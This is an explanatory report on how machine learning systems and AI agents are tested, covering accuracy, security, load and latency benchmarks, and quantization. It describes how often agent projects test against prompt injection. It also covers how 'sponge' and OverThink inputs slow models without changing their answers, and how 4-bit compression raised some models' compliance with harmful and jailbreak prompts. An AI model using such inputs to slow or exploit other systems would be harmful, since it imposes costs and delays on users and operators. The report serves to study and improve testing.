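One of the confirmed bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The program is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of its actions. It did so in simple cases, but missed secrets stored in a list inside another list. An agent with this bug could complete every benchmark task correctly and still write its user's password to a file.

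## What researchers and developers actually test

Correctness ranks first among tested properties in the published counts that list it separately. Tests of speed, robustness and basic security are more common than suggested by the frequent complaint that machine learning practitioners test accuracy and little else. Tests against deliberate attacks are much rarer. It is hard to say how common safety tests are, because most of the counts either leave safety out or combine it with security.

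No single count covers all testing of machine learning systems. Some researchers have sorted papers by the property being tested, others have searched public code for tests, and one group has asked practitioners what they test. These methods measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Research papers

Zhang and colleagues collected 144 papers on machine learning testing that had appeared by June 2019 and sorted them by the property each one focused on. De Martino and Palomba recorded every property addressed in 69 papers on non-functional requirements. Their list includes accuracy because they class it as non-functional.

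| Property | Zhang and colleagues, 144 papers | De Martino and Palomba, 69 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness or accuracy | 38.7% | 77% |
| Robustness | 26.8%, together with security | 52% |
| Security | Included in robustness | 35% |
| Speed and efficiency | Under 4% | 35% |
| Fairness | 12.0% | 28% |
| Privacy | Under 4% | 10% |
| Safety | Not a category | 10% |

A paper can count several times in the right-hand column, so its percentages add up to well over 100. If a paper makes an image classifier faster and reports how much accuracy is lost, De Martino and Palomba would count it under both speed and accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues would probably count it only under efficiency. This difference in counting may explain much of the gap between the two figures for speed.

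The 38.7% probably understates the attention accuracy gets, because the survey left out work on standard measures such as precision and recall, and the figure mainly covers newer techniques for finding wrong answers. The range of systems tested was also narrow. Of the 144 papers, 119 tested models that learn from labelled examples, and only one tested a model that learns by acting and receiving rewards.

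De Martino and Palomba's sample has the opposite bias, because they looked for papers about non-functional requirements. Robustness and security should be more common in such a sample than in machine learning research generally, yet accuracy was still the most common property. Only 5 of the 69 papers came from a keyword search, and most of the rest came from going through leading conferences and journals. In 31 papers the relevant information was mostly implicit, so De Martino and Palomba had to infer which property was being studied. The sample is a poor guide to research on chatbots and agents, because 47 of the papers are about computer vision and only 9 are about language.

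### What papers measure and what users need

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examines how researchers test their models. It covers 200 papers from three leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on images. For each paper, it records the metrics, the source of the test data and how the researchers dealt with uncertainty. All but five of the papers evaluated a model.

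Accuracy in the narrow sense (including its complement, the error rate) appeared in 76 of the remaining 195 papers, or 39%. Most of the others used related measures, such as precision, which is the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Hutchinson and colleagues sorted the metrics into nine categories, all of which measure how well a model's outputs fit the reference data, not time, cost or harm.

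In 175 papers, at least some of the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Only 53 papers used test data from a different distribution, so the other 142 lacked this evidence of how their models cope with change. Only 31 papers tested whether differences were statistically significant, though phrases like "significantly better" were fairly common, and 26 gave error bars or some other measure of variation. Few papers weighed accuracy against the resources a model uses, and none analysed fairness.

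The sample is small, and the researchers divided the papers among themselves, so other readers might have classified some differently. It also ends in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. Still, the imbalance is large enough that a few misclassified papers would not change the overall finding.

Hutchinson and colleagues accept that such tests suit much research. They distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which compares learning algorithms, from application-centric evaluation, which tries to predict what will happen when people use a model. Researchers who want to know which of two algorithms learns better can reasonably run both on the same familiar test set. A company that uses the same method to decide whether a model is fit for a job relies on assumptions that the researchers did not need.

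The paper identifies six of these assumptions and shows how they build on one another. The evaluation first aims to understand a model together with its "ecosystem", the people and software around it. Each assumption then replaces the quantity of interest with a simpler one, until only test-set accuracy remains. In the table, X is the input, Y the true answer and Ŷ the model's prediction. Lower-case letters stand for single cases, E is an average, P is a probability, and a prime marks test data. The right-hand column applies each assumption to the refund agent.

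| Assumption | What remains to be evaluated | What the refund agent's owner could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the consequences of using the model matter | Utility(Model + Ecosystem) | Whether customers agreed to the use of their old messages for training |
| Inputs, predictions and true answers capture the whole situation | Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) | Whether the staff who approve large refunds still read the requests |
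| The input stops mattering once the model has answered | Utility(Ŷ, Y) | A lower success rate for Spanish-speaking customers |
| Benefits and harms fit on one scale, and averaging them makes sense | E[Utility(ŷ, y)] | A customer who cannot pay the rent because a refund is late |
| All failures are equally bad | P(ŷ = y) | The difference between a polite refusal and a $5,000 payment |
| The test data resembles real use | P(ŷ′ = y′) | New kinds of request after launch |

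More careful tests usually drop only one or two of the assumptions. A robustness test on blurred photographs does not depend on the test data resembling real use, but it may still count every failure as equally bad. A fairness test that compares groups of people takes the input into account again, though it may still reduce each person's experience to a number.

Hutchinson and colleagues use the six assumptions to argue that accuracy leaves things out, but they did not measure how often companies make these assumptions. A company could publish an accuracy score while checking everything else internally. Testers can deal with unequal failures and missing groups by using more test cases or separate scores. But no test can settle whether it was right to train on customers' messages, because that is a question about consent.

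### Tests in open-source projects

Public code gives more direct evidence of what developers do, because many projects store their tests with the software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,129 open-source deep learning projects and found that 68% had no unit tests, which are short programs that each check one part of the code. Developers may have measured the accuracy of the models in those projects, but the code lacked even this ordinary functional testing.

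The true share without unit tests may be higher. Wang and colleagues counted a project as tested if "test" appeared in the name or path of one of its Python files, so a script called `test.py` that runs a model on its test set would qualify. The projects came from a website that links research papers to their code, and all used TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. Much of this code probably produced results for a paper and never became a product, so the figure is better evidence about research software than about commercial systems.

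In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023), Openja, Khomh and colleagues looked at fewer projects but read the tests themselves. They began with the 500 most popular machine learning repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept the 138 that contained a working model, at least five test files and a history of releases. They then kept only projects with tests in Python or C++, which left 11, a surprisingly steep drop given that these are the field's main languages. The 11 include Apollo, a platform for driverless cars, and DeepChem, which is used in drug discovery. The researchers sorted a sample of each project's tests by hand into 17 properties.

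At least 90% of the projects tested correctness, consistency, efficiency and resistance to "data poisoning". Only five projects tested security and privacy, and these tests made up at most 2% of the tests in each type of application. The highest share in a single project was 6.5%, in paperless-ng, a program that stores and indexes scanned documents, which can contain private data.

These projects therefore did not neglect efficiency, at least by name, but the category includes data storage and calls to other software as well as speed. One of the paper's examples of a timing test records how long a function takes but sets no limit that would make the test fail. Such a test could not show the refund agent's owner whether the agent answers within 5 seconds. Only about half of the projects tested memory use.

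The label "data poisoning" is also misleading. It normally means that an attacker has planted harmful examples in the training data, but the paper also uses it for resistance to ordinary errors in that data. Nearly every project has tests in this category, but the low figure for security makes it unlikely that nearly all of them test against attackers. The fairness category also includes tests for overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. Safety is not one of the 17 properties, even though one of the projects, Apollo, is software for driving cars. Some of Apollo's tests surely matter for safety, but the researchers would have had to classify them under another property.

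Finding security tests in five of only 11 projects would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 17% and 77%, even if the projects were a random sample.

In the newest count, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects that each had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) in May 2026. They recorded four overlapping kinds of test, one of which covers prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions.

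| Kind of test | Projects that have it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 137 (87.3%) | OpenHands, a coding agent, checks that it deletes old temporary workspaces |
| Security or safety | 95 (60.5%) | Browser Use checks that its agent cannot open forbidden websites |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) | Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, checks that its agent picks the expected tools |
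| Prompt injection and other adversarial input | 8 (5.1%) | Hermes Agent tests scheduled tools against injected instructions |

Most of these projects (60.5%) contain at least one test that their agent stays within some boundary, which suggests that developers do not ignore security. However, a project with a single such test counts the same as one with hundreds, so this figure and the 2% from Openja and colleagues could both be true of the same project. Likewise, the 87.3% does not show how much of the code the conventional tests cover, which varied widely among the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues examined.

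The last row is the most worrying. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which a web page, file or other untrusted text could influence a later action, such as running a command or disclosing data. They call these situations candidates for review, not confirmed weaknesses. Only 8 projects in the study had adversarial tests, so at least 37 of the 45 had none. Approval or authorisation controls are present in 39 of the 45, but a control that nobody has tested against an attack may not stop one, especially if the agent has another way to take the same action.

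Even 5.1% may be too high. One of the eight projects, oh-my-claudecode, is counted partly because it checks the order in which it assembles a prompt and rejects file names with suspicious characters. These precautions are sensible, but a program can pass such tests without any model reading a hostile instruction.

### What practitioners say they test

Researchers can also ask practitioners what they test, which should reveal tests that never reach a public repository. To validate its own list of quality attributes for machine learning components, the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed people at a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company in August and September 2025. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*. The 22 respondents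 named the properties they tested in their own words, and the researchers sorted the 128 answers into 44 groups.

Accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the answers. Latency (the delay before a response), bias and "inference quality" made up about 6% each, and most other properties came up only once or twice. Lewis and colleagues describe this as an overwhelming dominance of predictive quality, which seems too strong when four-fifths of the answers named other properties. If "inference quality" is another form of correctness, as its name suggests, the share for correctness rises to about a quarter, which is still a clear lead.

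The wording of the question makes the figures hard to interpret. The researchers asked what properties "do you (or should you) usually test for ML models", so someone who has never measured latency but thinks they should could have listed it. Such answers would make testing look broader than it is. The question also gave "non-functional requirements" and "quality attributes" as examples of properties, which might have led some people to leave out accuracy because it seemed too obvious to mention.

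The grouping has the opposite effect, because accuracy, recall and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) all went into one group, so a respondent who listed all three would have added three answers to it. 6% of 128 is about eight answers, so a few different respondents could have changed the ranking below first place. The survey is decent evidence that accuracy comes to mind first, but it cannot show what proportion of teams test any particular property.

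### Untested, unpublished or tested only in ordinary cases

Developers may have run security tests privately even when researchers find none in the public repository. The 157 agent projects include Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and companies of that size can test their agents on internal systems. They also have reasons not to publish every test, since working attacks would help attackers and a public test set can leak into the training data of later models.

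The 5.1% is therefore best read as the share of projects with visible adversarial tests, since developers of other projects may have tried attacks privately. Private testing is a less plausible explanation for missing tests in small volunteer projects, which have little reason to keep a separate set. It is also a weak explanation for the missing unit tests in research code, because unit tests are no use to an attacker and the researchers had already published the software.

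Publishing test results matters even when a company tests its models well in private. Suppose the refund agent's owner buys a model from a company that has tested it thoroughly against hidden instructions but released no results. The owner can't tell this company from one that ran no such tests. A sensible first step would be to ask the supplier for its results. If no one has tested the model for this, a new test is needed.

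In other cases the tests are public but cover only ordinary situations. For example, Dai and colleagues credit Browser Use with tests for filtering sensitive values out of action results, but Xiong and colleagues found the password bug in a related function. A survey that records whether a project tests the protection of secrets would still count Browser Use as doing so. Many of the research papers have a similar weakness, because they report tests only on data like the training data.

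These counts understate how many developers have tested a property at all, because they miss private tests. They also count easy tests the same as rigorous ones, which overstates how many developers have tested the property thoroughly. For security, this overstatement seems large, since 60.5% of agent projects have some test but only 5.1% have an adversarial one.

### Why other properties get less attention

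Accuracy and speed are both easy to measure, so difficulty can't explain why latency received only a third as many answers as accuracy. When Lewis and colleagues asked their respondents to rate 30 properties by how difficult they are to test, response time and resource use were among the five easiest.

A better explanation is that model developers often don't know what the rest of the system requires. According to Lewis and colleagues, organisations frequently fail to pass on the system's context and requirements, and treat the model as separate from the software around it. For example, the refund agent's owner might hire a data scientist, hand over a file of labelled requests and ask for a better model. The data scientist can calculate the model's accuracy straight away. They can also time its answers, but they can't tell whether those answers are fast enough if nobody has mentioned the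 5-second limit, the likely traffic or the type of server.

The way companies divide the work makes this more likely. In many organisations the model's developers are not part of the product team, and sometimes they work for another company. A team that adopts a ready-made model may have no contact with its developers. Lewis and colleagues take these explanations from earlier studies and did not test them in their own survey. The survey does give some support to another of their suggestions, that some model developers lack the skills to test beyond accuracy. More than half of the respondents either did not know about quality attributes or had only read about them.

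Difficulty explains more about security. Respondents rated "resistance", which the researchers define as the ability to safeguard against malicious purposes, as the hardest property to test. The next hardest were resilience (keeping up an acceptable service when technical problems occur), societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. A security test needs a threat model and realistic attacks, while the procedure for a timing test is obvious. The definition may have contributed to the rating, since "malicious purposes" is so broad. Some respondents may also have rated properties they had never tried to test.

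Many respondents complained that they often lacked ground truth, a reliable record of the right answer, particularly for language models. One pointed out that the best evidence often comes from what users do after the model has answered, and that companies don't always collect it. If the refund agent wrongly turns down a customer who then gives up, the mistake may go unrecorded. Missing ground truth is a serious problem for testing, but it isn't a reason to favor accuracy over other properties, because it affects accuracy at least as much, and testers can measure response time without it.

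Opinions were mixed on the importance of testing for health and safety risks, fairness and other social effects, and these properties drew the most ratings of "not important". In some cases this is reasonable, because a model that recommends films, for example, is unlikely to injure anyone. Lewis and colleagues suggest that developers may also think the results are not worth the effort, or may assume that somebody else deals with these risks, for example while collecting the data. That assumption is risky when a company buys its model from a supplier, because the supplier may assume that the buyer deals with them.

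Practitioners already seem to think broader testing is useful. All 22 respondents agreed that considering quality attributes would reveal more problems, and more kinds of problem, before a system goes into production. The statement's wording encouraged agreement, so this is weak evidence that broader testing works. But if the responses reflect what practitioners believe, giving developers the system's requirements and a practical way to test against them will probably change their testing more than telling them that accuracy isn't enough.

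## Testing speed, cost and resource use

A performance test runs a system on a set of requests and records how long it takes and how much memory, energy and money it uses. The hard part is choosing which requests to send, how fast to send them and which part of the system to time. For example, the refund agent's model could answer well within 5 seconds when a developer tries it alone, while customers using the finished product wait much longer.

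### What testers measure

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the complete answer. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so testers usually split their latency in two. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, defines the time to first token as the wait before any of the answer arrives. It includes the network, any queue and the time the model needs to process the prompt. The average time per later token is

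TPOT = (total latency − time to first token) / (number of output tokens − 1)

Gaikwad's document is one researcher's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. It has expired and has no official standing, but these two definitions match common usage.

If the refund agent's first token arrives after 0.8 seconds and a reply of 61 tokens is complete after 3.8 seconds, the time per later token is 3.0 / 60, or 50 milliseconds. That is much faster than most people read, so a customer would mainly notice the first 0.8 seconds. The owner's requirement to "answer within 5 seconds" could apply to the first token or the last. For a refund, the last is the sensible choice, because the harness can't issue the payment until the model has finished specifying it.

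Averages hide slow answers, so testers report percentiles. The 99th percentile, or P99, is the time within which 99% of requests finish. The refund agent's requirement is a P99 of 5 seconds. Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 measurements for a P99 and 10,000 for a P99.9. The agent's 500 accuracy cases were not timed, and would be too few anyway. A system that exactly met the requirement would produce about five answers slower than 5 seconds in 500, but the number could easily be two or nine by chance.

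Throughput is the number of requests or tokens a system completes per second across all its users. A tester has to say whether failed requests count, because including them can give a high throughput to a server that is quickly returning error messages.

A language model keeps intermediate results in memory for every token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. Memory use therefore grows with the length of each conversation and the number of simultaneous users. When memory runs out, some servers discard a request's stored results and recompute them later, which delays the response. A test with short messages and a single user would never trigger this delay.

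MLCommons, the industry group that runs the main shared benchmark, measures the electricity a whole system draws at the wall socket. Its *Benchmark Suite Results* warns that MLCommons has not validated other power figures, such as the rating of a power supply. Energy per request is average power divided by throughput, so a server that draws 2 kilowatts and completes four requests a second uses 500 joules per request.

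All these results depend on which parts of the system the tester measures. Gaikwad distinguishes the engine that runs the model, the service around it with its login checks and safety filters, and the complete system with its tools and repeated model calls. A supplier's figure for the engine may be accurate but of little use in judging the refund agent, because customers also wait for the filters, the order database and the payment service.

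### A load test, step by step

A load test measures how much traffic a system can handle before it exceeds a latency limit. The tester first collects typical requests, ideally from real use, and sends them at a low rate with random gaps between them. After a warm-up period, the tester records the 99th-percentile latency (P99) over enough requests for a reliable estimate, then raises the rate and measures again. The highest rate at which the system still meets the limit is its sustainable load.

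The table shows possible results of such a test for a simplified refund agent that makes one model call per request. The server handles one call at a time and takes a quarter of a second on average, so its capacity is four calls a second. The figures come from the standard formula for the simplest kind of queue, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying processing times.

| Calls per second | Share of capacity | Average latency | P99 latency |
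|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.28 s | 1.3 s |
| 2.0 | 50% | 0.5 s | 2.3 s |
| 3.0 | 75% | 1.0 s | 4.6 s |
| 3.2 | 80% | 1.25 s | 5.8 s |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 s | 11.5 s |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5.0 s | 23 s |

The agent exceeds its 5-second limit at about 77% of capacity. At 90%, the average is still 2.5 seconds, well under the limit, so a developer who looked only at averages would miss the problem.

The formula for the average is

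average latency = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average processing time and ρ is the share of capacity in use. Latency grows sharply near capacity because requests arrive in bunches. A server can't use the idle seconds before a bunch to work ahead, so it has to clear the backlog afterwards with whatever capacity the new arrivals leave over. At 50% load, half the server is free for this. At 95% only a twentieth is, and the next bunch usually arrives before the backlog has gone.

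Model servers process many requests together in batches. Up to a point, batching lets a busier server complete more work, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* describes throughput levelling off once enough users are active at once. Beyond that point, additional users mostly increase waiting time.

A badly designed load test can miss the problem. Some tools simulate a fixed number of users, each of whom sends a new request only after receiving an answer to the previous one. Gaikwad calls this a closed-loop load and points out that it cannot exceed the system's capacity, because the simulated users slow down whenever the server does. If a faulty product makes thousands of real customers ask for refunds on the same morning, they will keep arriving however long the queue is. An open-loop test can reproduce this surge because it sends requests at a set rate without waiting for answers.

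### Requests that need several calls

An agent often calls its model many times for one request. The refund agent might read the message, look up the order, check the returns policy, propose a refund and so on, with each call depending on the previous one. If it needs ten calls in a row, and each has an independent 1% chance of stalling for more than 5 seconds, the share of requests that meet at least one stall is

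1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

The agent misses the 99% target by a wide margin even though each call meets it. At 100,000 requests a month, about 9,600 customers would wait too long, while the requirement allows 1,000. To limit affected requests to 1%, the chance of a stall would have to be about 0.1% per call.

The calculation assumes that stalls are independent. If they cluster, for instance because the server is overloaded for a few minutes each evening, some requests will stall several times and the total share of requests affected will be lower, though never below 1%. Only timing whole requests can show which case applies. Gaikwad's draft calls this measure task completion latency and recommends also recording how many model calls each task needed. If an agent is slow because it repeats a failing step, a faster server won't fix the cause.

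### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference is the main shared benchmark for the speed of systems that run trained models. Its organiser, MLCommons, sets the model, the data and a minimum accuracy for each test, and companies submit results from their own hardware. A standard program generates the requests in one of four patterns.

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One at a time, each after the last is finished | 90th-percentile latency |
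| Multiple stream | Eight at a time, each group after the last is finished | 99th-percentile latency |
| Server | At random intervals, as from many independent users | Highest request rate within a 99th-percentile latency limit |
| Offline | All at once | Throughput, with no latency limit |

The server scenario, the load test described above, has different time limits for each task under the 2025 rules. An object detector must respond within 100 milliseconds. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, has 2 seconds to produce the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one. For Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model that is given long documents, MLCommons allows 6 seconds and 175 milliseconds to balance the demands of long inputs against usability. Some products need much tighter limits. A system that only just met the DeepSeek-R1 limits could take 2 + 60 × 0.08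 = 6.8 seconds to produce the refund agent's 61-token reply.

The accuracy rule prevents companies from making a system faster at the expense of its answers, for example by storing the model's numbers with too little precision. A submission usually has to keep 99% of the reference model's score, and some tests also have a stricter 99.9% version. The DeepSeek-R1 reference gets 81.9% of its questions right, so a submission needs about 81.1%. Several language tests also require answers to be at least 90% of the reference length, since a system could otherwise seem faster by writing less. The rule only limits the loss in score on the benchmark's own questions, so small losses could still be concentrated in cases that matter to a particular buyer.

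A latency limit can greatly reduce throughput. For version 6.0 of the benchmark, the chipmaker NVIDIA reported 2.5 million tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario, 1.6 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in an interactive scenario with tighter limits. The entries may come from systems of different sizes, so the latency limits may not account for all of the tenfold drop. Even so, a throughput figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long users waited for a response.

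The latest round, version 6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with results from a record 30 organisations. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a guide for buyers, the round added a coding agent test for small local machines and a test that times a chain of models as they find passages in a document collection and write an answer from them. The chain test is an important change because the other tests in the suite time a single model.

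Digital Matters also lists the round's limits. The announcement gives no prices or energy figures, so any claim about cost per token comes from a vendor. The results cover particular models, and speed on one does not reliably predict speed on another. The benchmark also measures the machines without the queues and usage limits of a commercial cloud service. Submitters tune their software for the test, which can affect results as much as the hardware does. Rißka, in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, reported large gains from better software on chips that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA already sold. A company that rents the same chips and installs standard software should expect lower speeds than the benchmark reports.

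### MLPerf Endpoints and agent workloads

MLCommons has started a second benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, because the first doesn't resemble the way people now use language models. In the first benchmark, the program that generates requests runs on the same system as the model. MLCommons (2026) explains that the new benchmark sends requests over a network to any address where a model is available, so it can test a commercial cloud service the same way as a company's own servers.

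Each submission reports results for several numbers of simultaneous users, and the published charts show how total throughput trades off against the speed each user sees. MLCommons draws the charts as steps instead of smooth curves because a line between two measured points can suggest a speed that no system reached, and can hide a sudden jump in P99 latency or a memory failure. However, a fixed number of simultaneous users is a closed-loop load, so the charts don't show what happens when requests arrive faster than the system can answer them.

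Version 1.0, from November 2026, tests agent work. Workato, an automation company that contributed part of the workload, describes more than 900 multi-step sessions in coding and business tasks, with over 30,000 requests to the model. The benchmark checks accuracy at three levels so that a system can't appear faster by cutting its answers short. It compares the model's tool calls with reference values during the speed runs, and a separate run on SWE-bench Verified measures whether the model can still complete whole tasks. The leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified matter less here than in a ranking of models, because the run checks whether faster serving has made the same model worse.

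NVIDIA (2026) used this benchmark to announce that its new Vera Rubin system delivers over ten times the throughput per kilowatt of its predecessor, GB300. The published figures for the model Kimi K3 show what this claim includes.

| | Vera Rubin (provisional) | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
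| 90th-percentile time to first token | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |

Vera Rubin's efficiency is correctly calculated at about 410 tokens per second per kilowatt, against 37 for the old system. But the comparison only requires both systems to give each user an average of at least 50 tokens a second, and sets no common limit on the wait for the first token. One in ten responses from Vera Rubin took more than 4.7 seconds to begin, twice as long as on the old system. The power figures are also the amounts provisioned, which can differ from what the systems draw. Vera Rubin is probably much more efficient, but an owner with a 5-second limit couldn't run it at this setting and would have to compare the two systems at a lower load.

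### Why the input matters

The time a language model takes depends heavily on the request, whereas most ordinary functions take about as long on one customer's data as on another's. The time to process a prompt grows roughly in proportion to its length, and a longer answer takes more steps to generate. One long request can also delay short ones behind it in the same queue, so a customer's waiting time depends partly on what other customers have sent.

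Agents make this worse because each call usually includes the history of the session. In the sessions that NVIDIA analysed from the Endpoints workload, the median input grew from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. To reduce the work, servers store results from earlier calls and process only the new input. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), an open benchmark for serving coding agents, reports that this avoids reprocessing more than 95% of input tokens. At that rate, a server would have to process fewer than 10,000 tokens of a 200,000-token input.

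A load test can overstate or understate speed, depending on how much earlier work the server can reuse. Sending the same 20 messages over and over lets the server reuse its work, so it will seem faster than it is. Random text gives it nothing to reuse, so an agent that always begins with the same long instructions will seem slower than it is.

#### Inputs that exhaust resources

Some inputs make a model do far more work than usual, and an attacker can search for them. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov et al., 2021) introduced the idea of searching for inputs that maximise a neural network's energy use or latency instead of causing a wrong answer. On language models, these inputs often raised both by a factor of about 30. The effect on image models was much smaller, probably because a typical image classifier does nearly the same calculations for every picture. In a test on Microsoft's translation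 service, the response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

Reasoning models are more exposed to attacks that slow them down, because they decide how much to write before they answer. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar and colleagues placed distracting material in documents that a model consulted while answering a question. They measured slowdowns of up to 18 times on one set of questions and up to 46 times on another. The models still gave appropriate answers, so an accuracy test would have missed the attack.

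A few such requests can raise costs and slow the service for everyone. If 1% of the refund agent's requests took 46 times the usual work, the average work per request would rise by 45%, and so would a bill based on usage. A server running at a safe 60% of capacity would rise to 87%, where queues grow quickly. The natural defence is a cap on the tokens, steps and time that one request may use. A tester can check the cap by sending expensive requests alongside ordinary ones and measuring whether the ordinary ones still meet their response-time limit. The cap also needs a functional test, because it will cut off some honest customers with complicated orders.

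### Measuring accuracy and cost together

Comparing systems by cost per request is misleading when they fail at different rates. If the refund agent's 500 test cases cost $25 in model fees and 460 succeed, the cost is 5 cents per request but 5.4 cents per completed task. Neither figure includes the cost of handling failures. Suppose a cheaper model costs 3 cents a request and succeeds 85% of the time, and each failure takes $4 worth of staff time. Including staff time, the original agent costs 37 cents a request (5 cents plus 8% of $4), and the cheaper one costs 63 cents (3 cents plus 15% of $4).

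In other cases, the more expensive system is no more accurate. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate coding agents with simple baselines, such as asking the same model again when its code failed the example tests. The best baseline was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much. Researchers who reported only accuracy had credited elaborate designs with gains that repeated attempts could also achieve.

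Kapoor and colleagues later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025), which reports accuracy and cost side by side. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Readers can look for agents that no other agent beats on both measures, instead of ranking them by score alone. Surprisingly, telling a model to reason for longer, which normally costs more, lowered accuracy in most comparisons.

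Any such comparison goes out of date when prices change or new models come out. If a cheaper model with the same overall score came out, the refund agent's owner would have good reason to try it, but would need to rerun the 500 cases and the load test before switching, because models with equal scores can behave differently.

This comparison should also include speed. Gaikwad proposes measuring agentic goodput, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while meeting its other stated objectives. If 92% of the refund agent's actions are right and 99% of its answers are on time, the share that are both right and on time could be anywhere from 91% to 92%. For the ten-call agent above, where only 90.4% of answers are on time, that share could be as low as 82.4%. To find the actual share, the tester has to record both results for each request, because the separate percentages don't show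 how many answers are both slow and wrong.

### Whether developers neglect performance

Chip companies compete openly on MLPerf scores because speed helps sell their chips. MLCommons counts more than 90,000 reproducible MLPerf results and over 125 member organisations. Lewis and colleagues write that testing is largely limited to properties such as accuracy and ignores requirements like throughput and resource use, but this is hard to accept for the infrastructure that runs models.

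The complaint is more convincing for finished agents. The counts of developers' tests in the previous section don't separate out load tests of whole agents, so there is no good figure for how often developers run them. However, the public benchmarks don't cover such tests. MLPerf Endpoints tests a model server under realistic agent traffic, but doesn't include a company's own tools, databases and approval steps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs complete agents and records what they cost, but doesn't increase the request rate to find the point at which they become too slow.

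Existing techniques can close this gap. Ma and colleagues write that developers can apply conventional methods, including performance and stress testing, directly to the ordinary software around a language model. They recommend testing with many simultaneous users, long conversations and large inputs. The main difficulty is building a realistic copy of everything the agent depends on. A load test should not send out thousands of real refunds, so the refund agent's developer needs a stand-in for the payment service. If the stand-in replies instantly and the real service takes 2 seconds, an agent that is too slow for its customers will pass the test.

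## How a deployed system comes to differ from the one that was tested

The refund agent scored 92% when its developer tested an uncompressed copy of the model on a lightly loaded server, with that month's returns policy. Customers may get a compressed copy on a busy server, with different instructions and eventually a different policy. Any of these changes can alter what the agent does, and the owner won't know by how much unless someone tests it again.

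### Compression

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, which usually take up 16 bits each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits. In its simplest form, a program chooses a step size s and rounds every weight w to the nearest multiple:

w′ = s × round(w / s)

Four bits can represent only 16 values. If s is 0.1, these could be −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. The weights 0.34, −0.27 and 0.08 would become 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. A unit that multiplies them by inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and adds the results would output 0.60 instead of 0.65. If 0.65 were the refund agent's score for "approve" and "decline" scored 0.62, the rounding would reverse the decision. Most choices aren't that close, so a compressed model usually writes sensible text. Compression also shrinks 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, including the step sizes.

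Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as Dutta and colleagues found in 2024. Kaya measured a similar effect on refusals in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). The experiment gave harmful requests to three small chat models and their compressed copies, with the first words of a compliant reply already filled in. Compression to 8 bits changed whether the reply was judged harmful for 3 to 10% of the prompts, depending on the model. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies did not shift significantly.

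At 4 bits, two of the models changed in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of the prompts, up from 18.0%. When Llama-3.2-3B had to start its own replies, it complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

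Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, whereas reversing the sign of the actual rounding errors reversed the estimated shift. The outcome therefore depends on how a particular program rounds particular weights, and the number of bits predicts it poorly.

Developers may check a compressed model's general quality and assume that compression hasn't made it less safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 45 compressed versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. The paper measured quality by how closely the answers matched reference answers in meaning. In ten versions, quality improved or fell by no more than about 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. The table shows four of these versions.

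| Model and compression method | Change in quality | Change in refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |

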